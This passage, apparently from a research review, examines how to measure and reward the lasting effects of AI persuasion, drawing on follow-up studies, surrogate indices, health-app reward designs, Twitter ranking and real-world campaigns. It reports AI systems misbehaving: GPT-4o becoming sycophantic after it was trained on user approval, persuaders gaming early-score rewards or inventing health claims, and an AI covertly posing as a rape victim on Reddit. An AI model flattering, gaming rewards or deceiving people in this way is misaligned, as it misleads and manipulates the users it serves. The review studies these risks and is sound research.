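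Studies of moral views have found less fading, but over shorter periods. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if below 5. Two weeks later, 47 of them came back.

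| The chatbot argued for | Rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger because the standardised effect sizes were larger at the second measurement. But the ratings right after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly, so it is safer to conclude only that the effect hadn't noticeably faded. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. How long the effect lasted depended on the question, because the chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had gone after two weeks.

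Two other studies followed people for two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who had talked to a chatbot that favoured moral rules lost part of their initial shift but stayed above their starting point, while those whose chatbot favoured good consequences showed no significant loss. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which the gain in humility, compared with a control group, was 0.187 points both immediately and after 14 days. But the confidence interval for the loss runs up to 0.091 points, so the experiment can't rule out that about half the gain disappeared.

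How durable an effect looks also depends on the comparison group. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) analyses an experiment in which one group talked to an AI that addressed a misconception, another talked to an AI about something neutral, and a third was given a textbook explanation. Over two months, the gap in belief between the two AI groups narrowed by about 16 points. Only 6 of those points came from corrected participants returning to the misconception. The other 10 came from the neutral group, whose belief in the misconception fell without any correction. The AI's effect hardly changed when measured against the textbook group.

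The neutral group also lost the most participants, with 80% returning compared with 88% and 92% in the others. If the missing people believed the misconception much more strongly than the researchers assumed, more of the narrowing would be due to real forgetting. Without a control group, a developer who rewarded a persuader for each listener's retained belief shift couldn't separate forgetting from other causes of change, such as dropout.

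### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Most of these studies follow up a single session, whereas many people return to the same chatbot repeatedly. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations from 770 Italian adults who each talked to a language model once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After ten exchanges, participants rated how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

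A researcher could use these data to study whether people report less change each week, or whether the same person responds differently from week to week. The trust ratings may be the most useful. Participants rated their trust in language models before each chat, so the ratings in weeks two to four came a week after the previous conversation. Unlike a score taken at the end of a chat, these ratings could show whether trust grows or declines with repeated conversations.

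The data are weaker evidence about lasting changes of opinion. Someone who reports a change of 60 out of 100 every week could have moved steadily in one direction or back and forth. Carrillo and colleagues don't describe a group that went without AI, and they took the last measurement straight after the fourth chat. The models also behaved more like critical discussion partners than trained persuaders. They didn't argue for a fixed side, and the researchers told them to point out fallacies in the person's first message and then keep to the subject.

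Dropout is another problem. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 passed the quality checks. If people who disliked arguing with an AI tended to leave, the results would overstate how receptive the public is. A persuasive AI trained only on data from the people who stayed would receive no penalty for driving the others away.

### Lasting effects and good effects

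A lasting change in belief is easy to mistake for a beneficial one. Suppose a chatbot convinces a smoker that nicotine patches are as dangerous as cigarettes. If she still believes it ten months later, the chatbot gets the highest score for durability, even though she has spent that time avoiding a treatment that might have helped her. A conversation that persuades someone to get vaccinated can do lasting good even if their opinion of vaccines soon returns to what it was.

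A simple sum shows what a follow-up survey leaves out. Let $b_t$ be the part of the belief shift that remains in month t, and let v be the value to the listener of holding one point of that belief for a month. Then

$$\text{long-term value} = v \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t$$

The survey measures b. Someone has to work out v in another way, and when v is negative, a longer-lasting effect does more harm.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks and found that they judged misinformation better while an AI helped them. Over that time, agreement with the AI in their conversations rose from about 21% to 28.5%, while independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Agreeing more is sensible if the AI is usually right, but it leaves people no better at spotting misinformation on their own. A reward for accurate beliefs at the end of each session would not have captured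 this lack of improvement.

Rewarding a persuader for the share of its effect that lasts would be worse than rewarding it for the amount that lasts. A persuader that moved people by one point, all of which lasted, would score 100%, while the AI in the expert comparison would score about 14%, although its lasting effect was nearly twice as large. A persuader could maximise this score by telling people only what they would have come to believe anyway.

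### What a delayed reward costs

Even a developer who knows which lasting effects are good has to pay to measure them. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the effect to detect and σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Because the effect is squared, detecting 1.9 points instead of 12.9 takes (12.9/1.9)², or about 46 times as many people.

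The next table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points. Its last two rows also assume that differences between persuaders fade at the same rate as the AI's overall effect, and that a conversation's six replies contribute equally to what remains.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a control group, right after | 12.9 | 59 |
| AI with a control group, ten months later | 1.9 | about 2,700 |
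| Two persuaders that differ by 2.3 points right after, ten months later | 0.34 | about 84,000 |
| One of six replies with a neutral reply, ten months later | 0.32 | about 98,000 |

The third row matters most for training, because a developer usually wants to know which of two persuaders is better. In the *Science* experiments, the reward model added the 2.3 points shown there to the open Llama models' effect. A study with about 1,800 people per group could detect that difference right after the conversation.

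These figures count only people who answer the final survey. In the expert comparison, about 69% returned, so a study that needs 2,700 people per group at the end would have to start with about 4,000. At Talk2AI's completion rate, it would have to start with more than 9,000. Adjusting for each person's starting opinion would reduce these numbers, though a rating from ten months earlier predicts someone's current opinion less well than one from ten minutes earlier.

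The last row shows how hard it is to attribute an outcome to a single reply. Over ten months the listener also reads the news and talks to friends, and only large randomised groups can average out these influences. Giving all six replies the same delayed reward, as GRPO does, would avoid the comparison but couldn't single out a reply that contained a lie.

Delay slows training too. The Old Bailey prosecutors trained for 100 steps, and each step used new conversations from the latest version of the model. If the rewards for each step took ten months to arrive, training would take 83 years. A developer would instead have to collect one large batch of conversations, train a reward model to predict the late outcome, and use its predictions as immediate rewards.

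### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Medical researchers have long used this kind of shortcut. A cancer trial may measure whether a drug shrinks tumours because waiting to see who survives would take years. The early measure is called a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome:

$$\text{index}(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

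Here Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measures, and X is what the researcher knew about the person beforehand. The researcher learns this relationship from older data that includes people's late outcomes. A new experiment then only has to run long enough to collect the early measures.

Take a chatbot for smokers, with invented numbers. Older records show that each extra point of readiness raises a smoker's chance of having quit a year later by 2 percentage points, and that setting a quit date raises it by 10. A new chatbot increases readiness by 3 points and gets an extra 20% of smokers to set a date. The predicted effect on quitting is

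$$2 \times 3 + 10 \times 0.2 = 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The central assumption is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. In symbols, with W for whether the person got the new chatbot,

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Athey and colleagues assume that once you know a smoker's readiness, quit date and background, knowing which chatbot she talked to doesn't help you predict whether she will quit. They also assume that the older data and the new experiment are comparable, so that the same early measures predict the same late outcome in both. The new experiment must also assign people to the chatbot at random, or in a way the researcher can fully adjust for.

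Persuasion can easily break the central assumption. Suppose the false alarm about brain damage produces the same readiness and the same number of quit dates as honest questions, so its index is also 8. Some smokers later discover the lie and refuse treatment from their clinic, which lowers the quitting rate by 6 points. The real effect is then only 2 points, but the index stays at 8 because neither early measure records lost trust. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a method for dealing with some hidden influences on the outcome, but the method still assumes that an intervention affects the outcome only through the early measures.

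Training can also break comparability. In the older records, a smoker with a readiness of 6 may have been thinking about quitting for months. After a persuader has been trained on readiness, a smoker with a 6 may instead be frightened, and the score no longer predicts quitting as well. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If most ads are informative, people who click on one are more likely to buy the product. Clickbait gets clicks without creating interest in the product, so an index based on clicks overestimates its effect on sales.

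They suggest adding more early measures, such as how long people stay on the seller's website. For smokers, a developer could add a measure of trust in health advice. This should reduce the bias, but training a persuader on the new index would also reward it for raising the trust score, whether by honest or dishonest means.

The method has worked well in at least one setting. Athey and colleagues tested it on nine years of data from a Californian job-training programme, and measures from the first six quarters were enough to come close to the long-term effect. But a smoker's stated readiness to quit is much easier to inflate than a record of whether someone has a job, and nobody had trained the programme by trial and error to raise employment in the second quarter.

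Technology companies use surrogates constantly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that a product change rarely has opposite effects in the short run and the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measure, sometimes multiplied by a fixed factor.

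If the same held for persuasion, waiting to measure rewards would hardly matter for training. If every persuader kept 14% of its effect after ten months, the delayed rewards would all be smaller by the same factor, which wouldn't change the advantages that GRPO calculates. A long follow-up changes what the model learns only if the effects of some messages fade faster than others or eventually backfire. The expert comparison is so far consistent with effects fading at the same rate, since the AI led both times, but it compared types of persuader, not honest and dishonest messages.

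The exceptions in Sigerson and colleagues' review are a reason for caution. Facebook switched off several quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The workshop's participants also warned of "metric gaming". If people who use an app after 7 days also tend to use it after 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7 and raise the early number without affecting the later one. Training a persuader on an early score automates the search for such tricks.

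Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a company can afford only a few. A developer could follow up a random sample of conversations for a year and check whether the early score still ranks persuaders correctly. It would have to repeat the check after further training, because the retrained persuader may raise the early score in a new way.

### Measuring receptivity in health apps

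Some health apps avoid most of the delay because the behaviour they try to change happens every day. These apps, which researchers call just-in-time adaptive interventions, send short prompts to people's phones, record what happens next, and adjust when to send later ones. Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues define receptivity as a person's temporary ability and willingness to receive, process and use the support offered. Someone who is driving isn't able to use a suggestion to go for a walk, and someone who has already had four such suggestions that day may not be willing to.

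The easiest way to measure receptivity is to record whether and how quickly people open a prompt. But someone may open a prompt just to clear the screen, or take the walk it suggests without opening it. A better measure is whether the prompt changes behaviour, which requires knowing what would have happened without it.

A micro-randomised trial provides the comparison by randomising each moment as well as, or instead of, each person. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. For 42 days, the app had five chances a day to send each of 37 adults a suggestion, and it sent one with a probability of 30% each time. That makes up to 7,770 small experiments. Researchers can then estimate the conditional treatment effect for a situation, such as being at home in the evening, by comparing steps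 in the next 30 minutes with and without a suggestion. Unlike in the experiments on conversation, the same person contributes moments both with and without a suggestion.

In the HeartSteps data, how much someone had walked in the previous half hour strongly predicted how much they would walk in the next, but it didn't significantly predict whether a suggestion would help. An app that sent prompts when people were already active would therefore have appeared very successful, even though the prompts had little effect on how much people walked. The suggestions also became less effective the longer people were in the study, and when people had recently received many of them.

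Sensors made these trials possible because participants didn't have to answer a question after every prompt. A chatbot usually has to ask people about their beliefs, and the questions can be a burden. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) explores this problem in simulations built from the data of 42 HeartSteps users. Asking every time worked best when questions did no harm, but when they did a small delayed harm and the prompts were useful, the best of the tested systems learned when to ask.

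### How two apps account for later harm

A prompt can help now and make the next one less effective. An app that maximises only the immediate response will therefore tend to send too many. The second version of HeartSteps deals with this by keeping a running "dosage" for each person:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \mathbb{1}[\text{a suggestion was sent}]$$

The last term is 1 if the app has sent anything since the previous decision and 0 otherwise. With five decisions a day, a single suggestion keeps about 77% of its original weight a day later and about 17% a week later.

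Every night, the app estimates how much reward it will lose in future by sending a suggestion at each level of dosage. Liao and colleagues call this the delayed effect:

$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,[\,H(x, \text{don't send}) - H(x, \text{send})\,]$$

H is the expected total of future rewards, and γ is the discount factor. The app then calculates the probability that a suggestion's immediate benefit exceeds η, and sends one with that probability, kept between 10% and 80%. These limits keep every decision partly random, so the app can keep learning and researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

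For example, suppose the app estimates that a suggestion will raise its reward, the logarithm of the step count, by 0.10 (about 10% more steps), with a standard deviation of 0.05. The app then behaves as follows.

| Recent suggestions | Delayed effect | Probability that the benefit is larger | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0 | 98% | 80% |
| Some | 0.12 | 34% | 34% |
| Many | 0.20 | 2% | 10% |

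Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, puts the cost of prompts directly into the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, start with brushing quality, which an electric toothbrush records:

$$Q = \min(B - P,\; 180)$$

B is the number of seconds of brushing, and P is the number of seconds with too much pressure. The limit of 180 stops the app from encouraging people to brush for too long. The reward is

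$$R = Q - C$$

where the burden cost C is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt,

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B > 111]\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A > 0.5] + \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A > 0.8]$$

Here $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and $\bar A$ is the share of recent occasions on which the app sent a prompt, weighted toward the latest ones. The first part of the cost protects good brushers, who the researchers think are more easily annoyed. The second applies to anyone who has received prompts on more than about 80% of recent occasions.

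Trella and colleagues tuned the weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ in simulations. If both were 20, and the person brushed for 130 seconds with 10 seconds of excess pressure after a prompt, Q would be 120 and the rewards would be:

| Recent brushing quality | Recent prompts | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 0 | 120 |
| 80 | 85% | 20 | 100 |
| 115 | 60% | 20 | 100 |
| 115 | 85% | 40 | 80 |

In the last case, a prompt is worth sending only if it adds more than 40 seconds of good brushing. The designers have already specified roughly when another prompt would do more harm than good, so the system doesn't have to predict the whole future and can be quite simple.

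But they had little evidence for those figures. Their simulations used brushing data from only 13 people, none of whom had received prompts, so the researchers had to assume how people would react to too many. HeartSteps could at least estimate the delayed effect using data from people who had received suggestions.

Trella and colleagues judge the app by total brushing quality and subtract the burden cost only to help the app learn, so the cost isn't an ethical penalty either. If a prompt irritated people but they carried on brushing, the final evaluation would not include the irritation. A developer who thinks pestering people is wrong in itself would have to keep the cost in the evaluation too.

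Both apps have run in real trials. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports that 91 people used the learning version of HeartSteps and proposes a way to check whether the app really adapted to them. An app that makes partly random decisions can seem to have learned that someone prefers evening prompts when a few of those prompts just happened to work. The researchers rerun the algorithm many times on simulated users to see how often chance alone produces the same pattern.

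The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 dental patients in Los Angeles each used the app for 70 days, and that an engineering fault made the data from seven of them unusable. The app updated a single policy each week using everyone's data, because 140 decisions per person were too few to learn a separate policy for each. Trella and colleagues used the trial to study how the algorithm learned, and planned a second, randomised controlled phase for spring 2025. The first phase therefore shows that a reward penalising burden on users can run safely enough in practice, but not that it improves dental health.

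### From short prompts to open conversation

A chatbot for smokers could copy several parts of these designs. Each day a smoker opens the app, the chatbot could choose at random whether to bring up quitting, then record how many cigarettes she smokes that evening. Over a few months, this would show when raising the subject helps her, rather than just when she sounds agreeable. The developer could also track how much the chatbot has recently tried to persuade her, and stop rewarding it once further pressure has no health benefit, just as Oralytics gives no extra reward for brushing beyond 180 seconds.

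The dosage would be harder to define in a conversation. HeartSteps counts every suggestion equally, which is reasonable when they are all short and friendly, but one invented claim about brain damage may do more lasting harm than 20 polite reminders. A developer would have to weight each message by its content, which again requires a way to score manipulation.

Trella and colleagues also assume that a prompt can't make someone's next brushing session worse. That is plausible for toothbrushing reminders but false for smokers, since MIBot's clinicians found that planning too early can push people away from quitting. The chatbot would need more data to learn about immediate harm as well as delayed harm.

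A language model would also have far more to learn, because it chooses among a practically unlimited number of replies. HeartSteps and Oralytics choose between two actions based on a few facts about the person, and they get an objective measurement within hours. Even with daily measurements, a smoker would provide only about 90 results in three months, and each would follow a conversation of many replies.

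The biggest difference is that the apps' designers decide what the prompts can say, and the algorithm only chooses when to send them. With a badly designed reward, it could learn to send prompts too often or at bad times, but it couldn't learn to lie. A developer could keep this protection by training a small system to decide when a chatbot should raise the subject of quitting, while leaving the chatbot's words out of the reward. This would use what researchers have learned from the health apps about receptivity, but it wouldn't make the chatbot any better at choosing what to say.

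## Observation of deployed chatbots and feeds

Developers of large commercial chatbots, unlike the designers of HeartSteps and Oralytics, score the words themselves, and users supply part of the score. In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it scored replies from GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It had to withdraw the new version within days. OpenAI hadn't set out to make the model persuasive, but the case shows what can happen when users' approval becomes part of the reward.

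### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

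OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. Williams and colleagues had seen models learn to flatter simulated users in the same way.

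OpenAI normally tests such changes separately and then combines them, which can hide a problem that appears only in combination. Suppose a frank reply beats a flattering one by 4 points on the main signal, and each of three changes favours the flattering reply by 1.5 points. The frank reply still leads by 2.5 points with any one change and by 1 point with any two, but the flattering reply leads by 0.5 points with all three.

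The company also checked the combined model before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality, among other things | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | No specific test for sycophancy |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
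| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly "off" |

OpenAI released the new version because of its A/B test, which gave that version to some users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Both the test and the new reward counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a weakness because a model that has learned to earn approval by flattery will do well on any test that measures approval.

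Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as deception block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. But volunteers may not resemble other users, and they may like flattery just as much.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had explained more briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is closer to rewarding long-term impact, although rewarding satisfaction can create an influence incentive.

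OpenAI's accounts are good evidence about what the update contained and which warnings the company overruled, because it had little reason to invent embarrassing details. They are much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen some cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. To separate the causes, OpenAI could train a version with each combination of the changes (eight versions for three changes) and measure sycophancy in each. Neither account reports such a comparison or says how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had.

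The accounts also don't show how the update affected users. A *New York Times* article about people who spiralled after asking a chatbot questions prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case. Such stories justify an investigation, but they can't show how common the harm was or how much of it the update caused.

### Twenty tweets and a survey

Social media companies have rewarded their systems for users' reactions for much longer. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. A feed like this chooses messages by the response they are likely to get, although it doesn't argue for a position.

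Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without first seeing the algorithm's selection on their homepage.

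The next table shows how much the algorithm's tweets differed, in standard deviations, from the most recent ones. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
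| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

These differences can't come from whom people follow, because the recent tweets also came from accounts they had chosen. Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, in case people liked angry tweets. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Yet in Twitter's randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the most recent ones first, so a developer who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users were getting what they wanted.

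Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the tweets that person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that matched the person's existing views. A chatbot rewarded for what users say they value might therefore provoke them less but agree with them too readily.

The researchers built this third timeline as an exploratory exercise, using tweets they had already collected, and nobody used it as a feed. It can't show whether people would keep using such a feed, or whether they would view their opponents more favorably after a month. To find out, a platform would have to rank live feeds this way for randomly chosen users.

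### Why people click on things they don't want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a platform can misread its users even if its only aim is to make them happy. Their example is a bowl of crisps at a party. If you eat nearly all of it, the host can't tell from that whether to refill it, because you may love crisps or you may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

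In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and her real preferences are those of the thoughtful side. After each item in a feed, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also appeals to her impulsive side with probability p, and when it does, she goes on to the next one automatically. She can leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to her impulsive side.

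On average she wants 1/(1 − q) items. After she has had enough, her impulses carry her through another p/(1 − p). Let v be the average value of an item she wants, and W the value of whatever else she could do in that time. It follows that

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Here are four invented feeds, with v = 2 and W = 1.

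| Feed | Items she wants | Chance of an automatic next item | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50% | 11 | 9 |
| Better content | 18 | 50% | 19 | 17 |
| More compulsive content | 10 | 90% | 19 | 1 |
| Even more compulsive content | 10 | 95% | 29 | −9 |

The second and third feeds hold her attention equally long, but one gives her 17 times as much value. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. In the last row, her thoughtful side can foresee that a visit will leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. Engagement may therefore rise steadily until the user suddenly quits, without any warning from session length.

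The same could happen to a chatbot rewarded for long conversations. A smoker might talk to it every evening because it helps her plan, or because it always ends with a question she feels she has to answer. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should ignore engagement, since pursuing it is safe for some content, like the salad a host keeps refilling. They suggest adding even small amounts of other data to find out which kind of content a platform is serving. For instance, a developer could ask a sample of users the next day whether the conversation was worth their time.

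### Does laboratory persuasion work in the world?

People who take part in a persuasion experiment have agreed to give the AI their attention. Several writers argued in late 2026 that this explains why AI seems much less persuasive outside the laboratory.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points to the US midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. About 90% of that came from the Republican side, which lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence campaigns also seem to have had little success. In OpenAI's first report on campaigns that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

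The election result is weak evidence because many things can make polls wrong, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. Adverts are also one-way messages, whereas the strongest laboratory results come from conversations.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a congressional candidate in West Virginia whose campaign used a chatbot. The campaign sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. A Democratic firm that runs such chatbots reported more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, about 1.2%. It also said that 10% to 20% of the people who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour.

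These low response rates could hide a real effect. In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris on policy moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points out of 100 in her favour. If each of the 400 West Virginians moved by 4 points, the average change among everyone who got a text would be

$$\frac{400}{23{,}000} \times 4 \approx 0.07 \text{ points}$$

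No ordinary poll could detect that. The laboratory estimate could be right about conversations while the campaign as a whole achieved almost nothing.

This fits Simon's (2026) argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. An AI conversation costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes to reaching people.

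Tadepalli goes further and suspects that people who volunteer for studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. If so, each conversation would also have less effect in real campaigns than in studies. The texting figures can't show whether this is true, because they don't include a comparison group or a later measure of opinion.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. Linch also notes that the donations in those experiments were fractions of a pound, so they may be weak evidence about larger gifts. But laboratory tests may understate AI's persuasive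 ability, since researchers can't ethically use every method open to a dishonest campaign.

One team covertly tested AI on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. According to Linch, its anonymous accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The AI posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. This shows that AI persuasion can work outside a laboratory without the targets noticing. But people on that forum have already asked others to change their minds, so the test doesn't show that AI can get people's attention in the first place.

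### Influence that nobody notices

The Reddit case also supports the reply to sceptics that successful influence may be hard to see. An experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026 supports the same reply for people at work. The Insider's Russian-language news report *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* says that 50 professional data analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative with the help of an AI agent. They made four choices, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin toss secretly decided which option the agent would favour, and the researchers forbade the agent to mislead anyone.

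The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected without its influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the source. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, another Russian-language report, adds that 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. A survey that asked these people whether AI had changed their minds would have missed much of its effect.

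The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary work. The effect was also smaller for the final decision. When the agent favoured expanding the cooperative's programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it argued against expansion.

Political influence can also be hard to trace. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. In one case, Russian operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.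 Polish readers would have had no reason to suspect a Russian campaign. However, AI played a fairly small part, since the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their records are a poor measure of success.

Audience size is also a poor measure of persuasion, because people can follow an account without believing it. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* reports that nearly 80,000 people followed a network of fake American accounts created by Iranian AI agents. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the number and quality of such campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the largest laboratory studies, also calls the real-world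 impact uncertain.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about unwanted messages, which most people never answer. Their argument applies much less to a chatbot that people already consult about their health, work or relationships, because those users are already paying attention.

### What usage logs can't settle

A company that runs a chatbot has records of millions of conversations. An auditor can use them to study the chatbot's behaviour, for example by counting false claims, looking for manipulative tactics, and checking whether the model treats vulnerable people differently. It is much harder to learn from the records how the conversations affected people.

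The logs include only people who chose to talk. The West Virginia campaign learned almost nothing about the 22,600 voters who didn't reply, and the 400 who did may have been unusually open to persuasion or may already have supported the candidate. One company that supplies campaign chatbots scores each voter's support from 0 to 100 during the conversation. If the average score rose after a change to the chatbot, the new version might be more persuasive, or it might just have driven away voters who disagreed with it.

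Researchers also cannot tell from a log what the same people would have done without the chatbot. Someone who opens a stop-smoking app on New Year's Day may be about to quit anyway. The log also usually ends when the user closes the app. A user who never comes back may have quit smoking, switched to another chatbot or given up. A reward for return visits would score all three outcomes as failures, even though the app is meant to help people quit.

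### Randomised rollouts with later surveys

A company could answer more of these questions by offering a chatbot to a random half of eligible people and later surveying both halves, including those who never used it. For example, it could do this with 200,000 smokers and ask them six months later whether they have quit.

| Group | People | Quit | Quit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the chatbot and used it | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
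| Offered the chatbot but didn't use it | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Everyone offered the chatbot | 100,000 | 11,000 | 11% |
| Not offered the chatbot | 100,000 | 10,500 | 10.5% |

Users quit twice as often as non-users, so the chatbot appears to raise the quit rate by 10 percentage points. But the random groups differ by only 0.5 points. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, and nobody in the other group got access, the whole difference must come from the 10% who used the chatbot:

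$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{11\% - 10.5\%}{10\%} = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The other 5 points of the apparent effect come from who chose to use it. The example assumes that everyone answers the survey, and uneven dropout would bring the selection problem back. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size formula, the company would also need about 60,000 people per group to detect a difference of 0.5 points in this example. Most academic studies cannot recruit that many people, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can.

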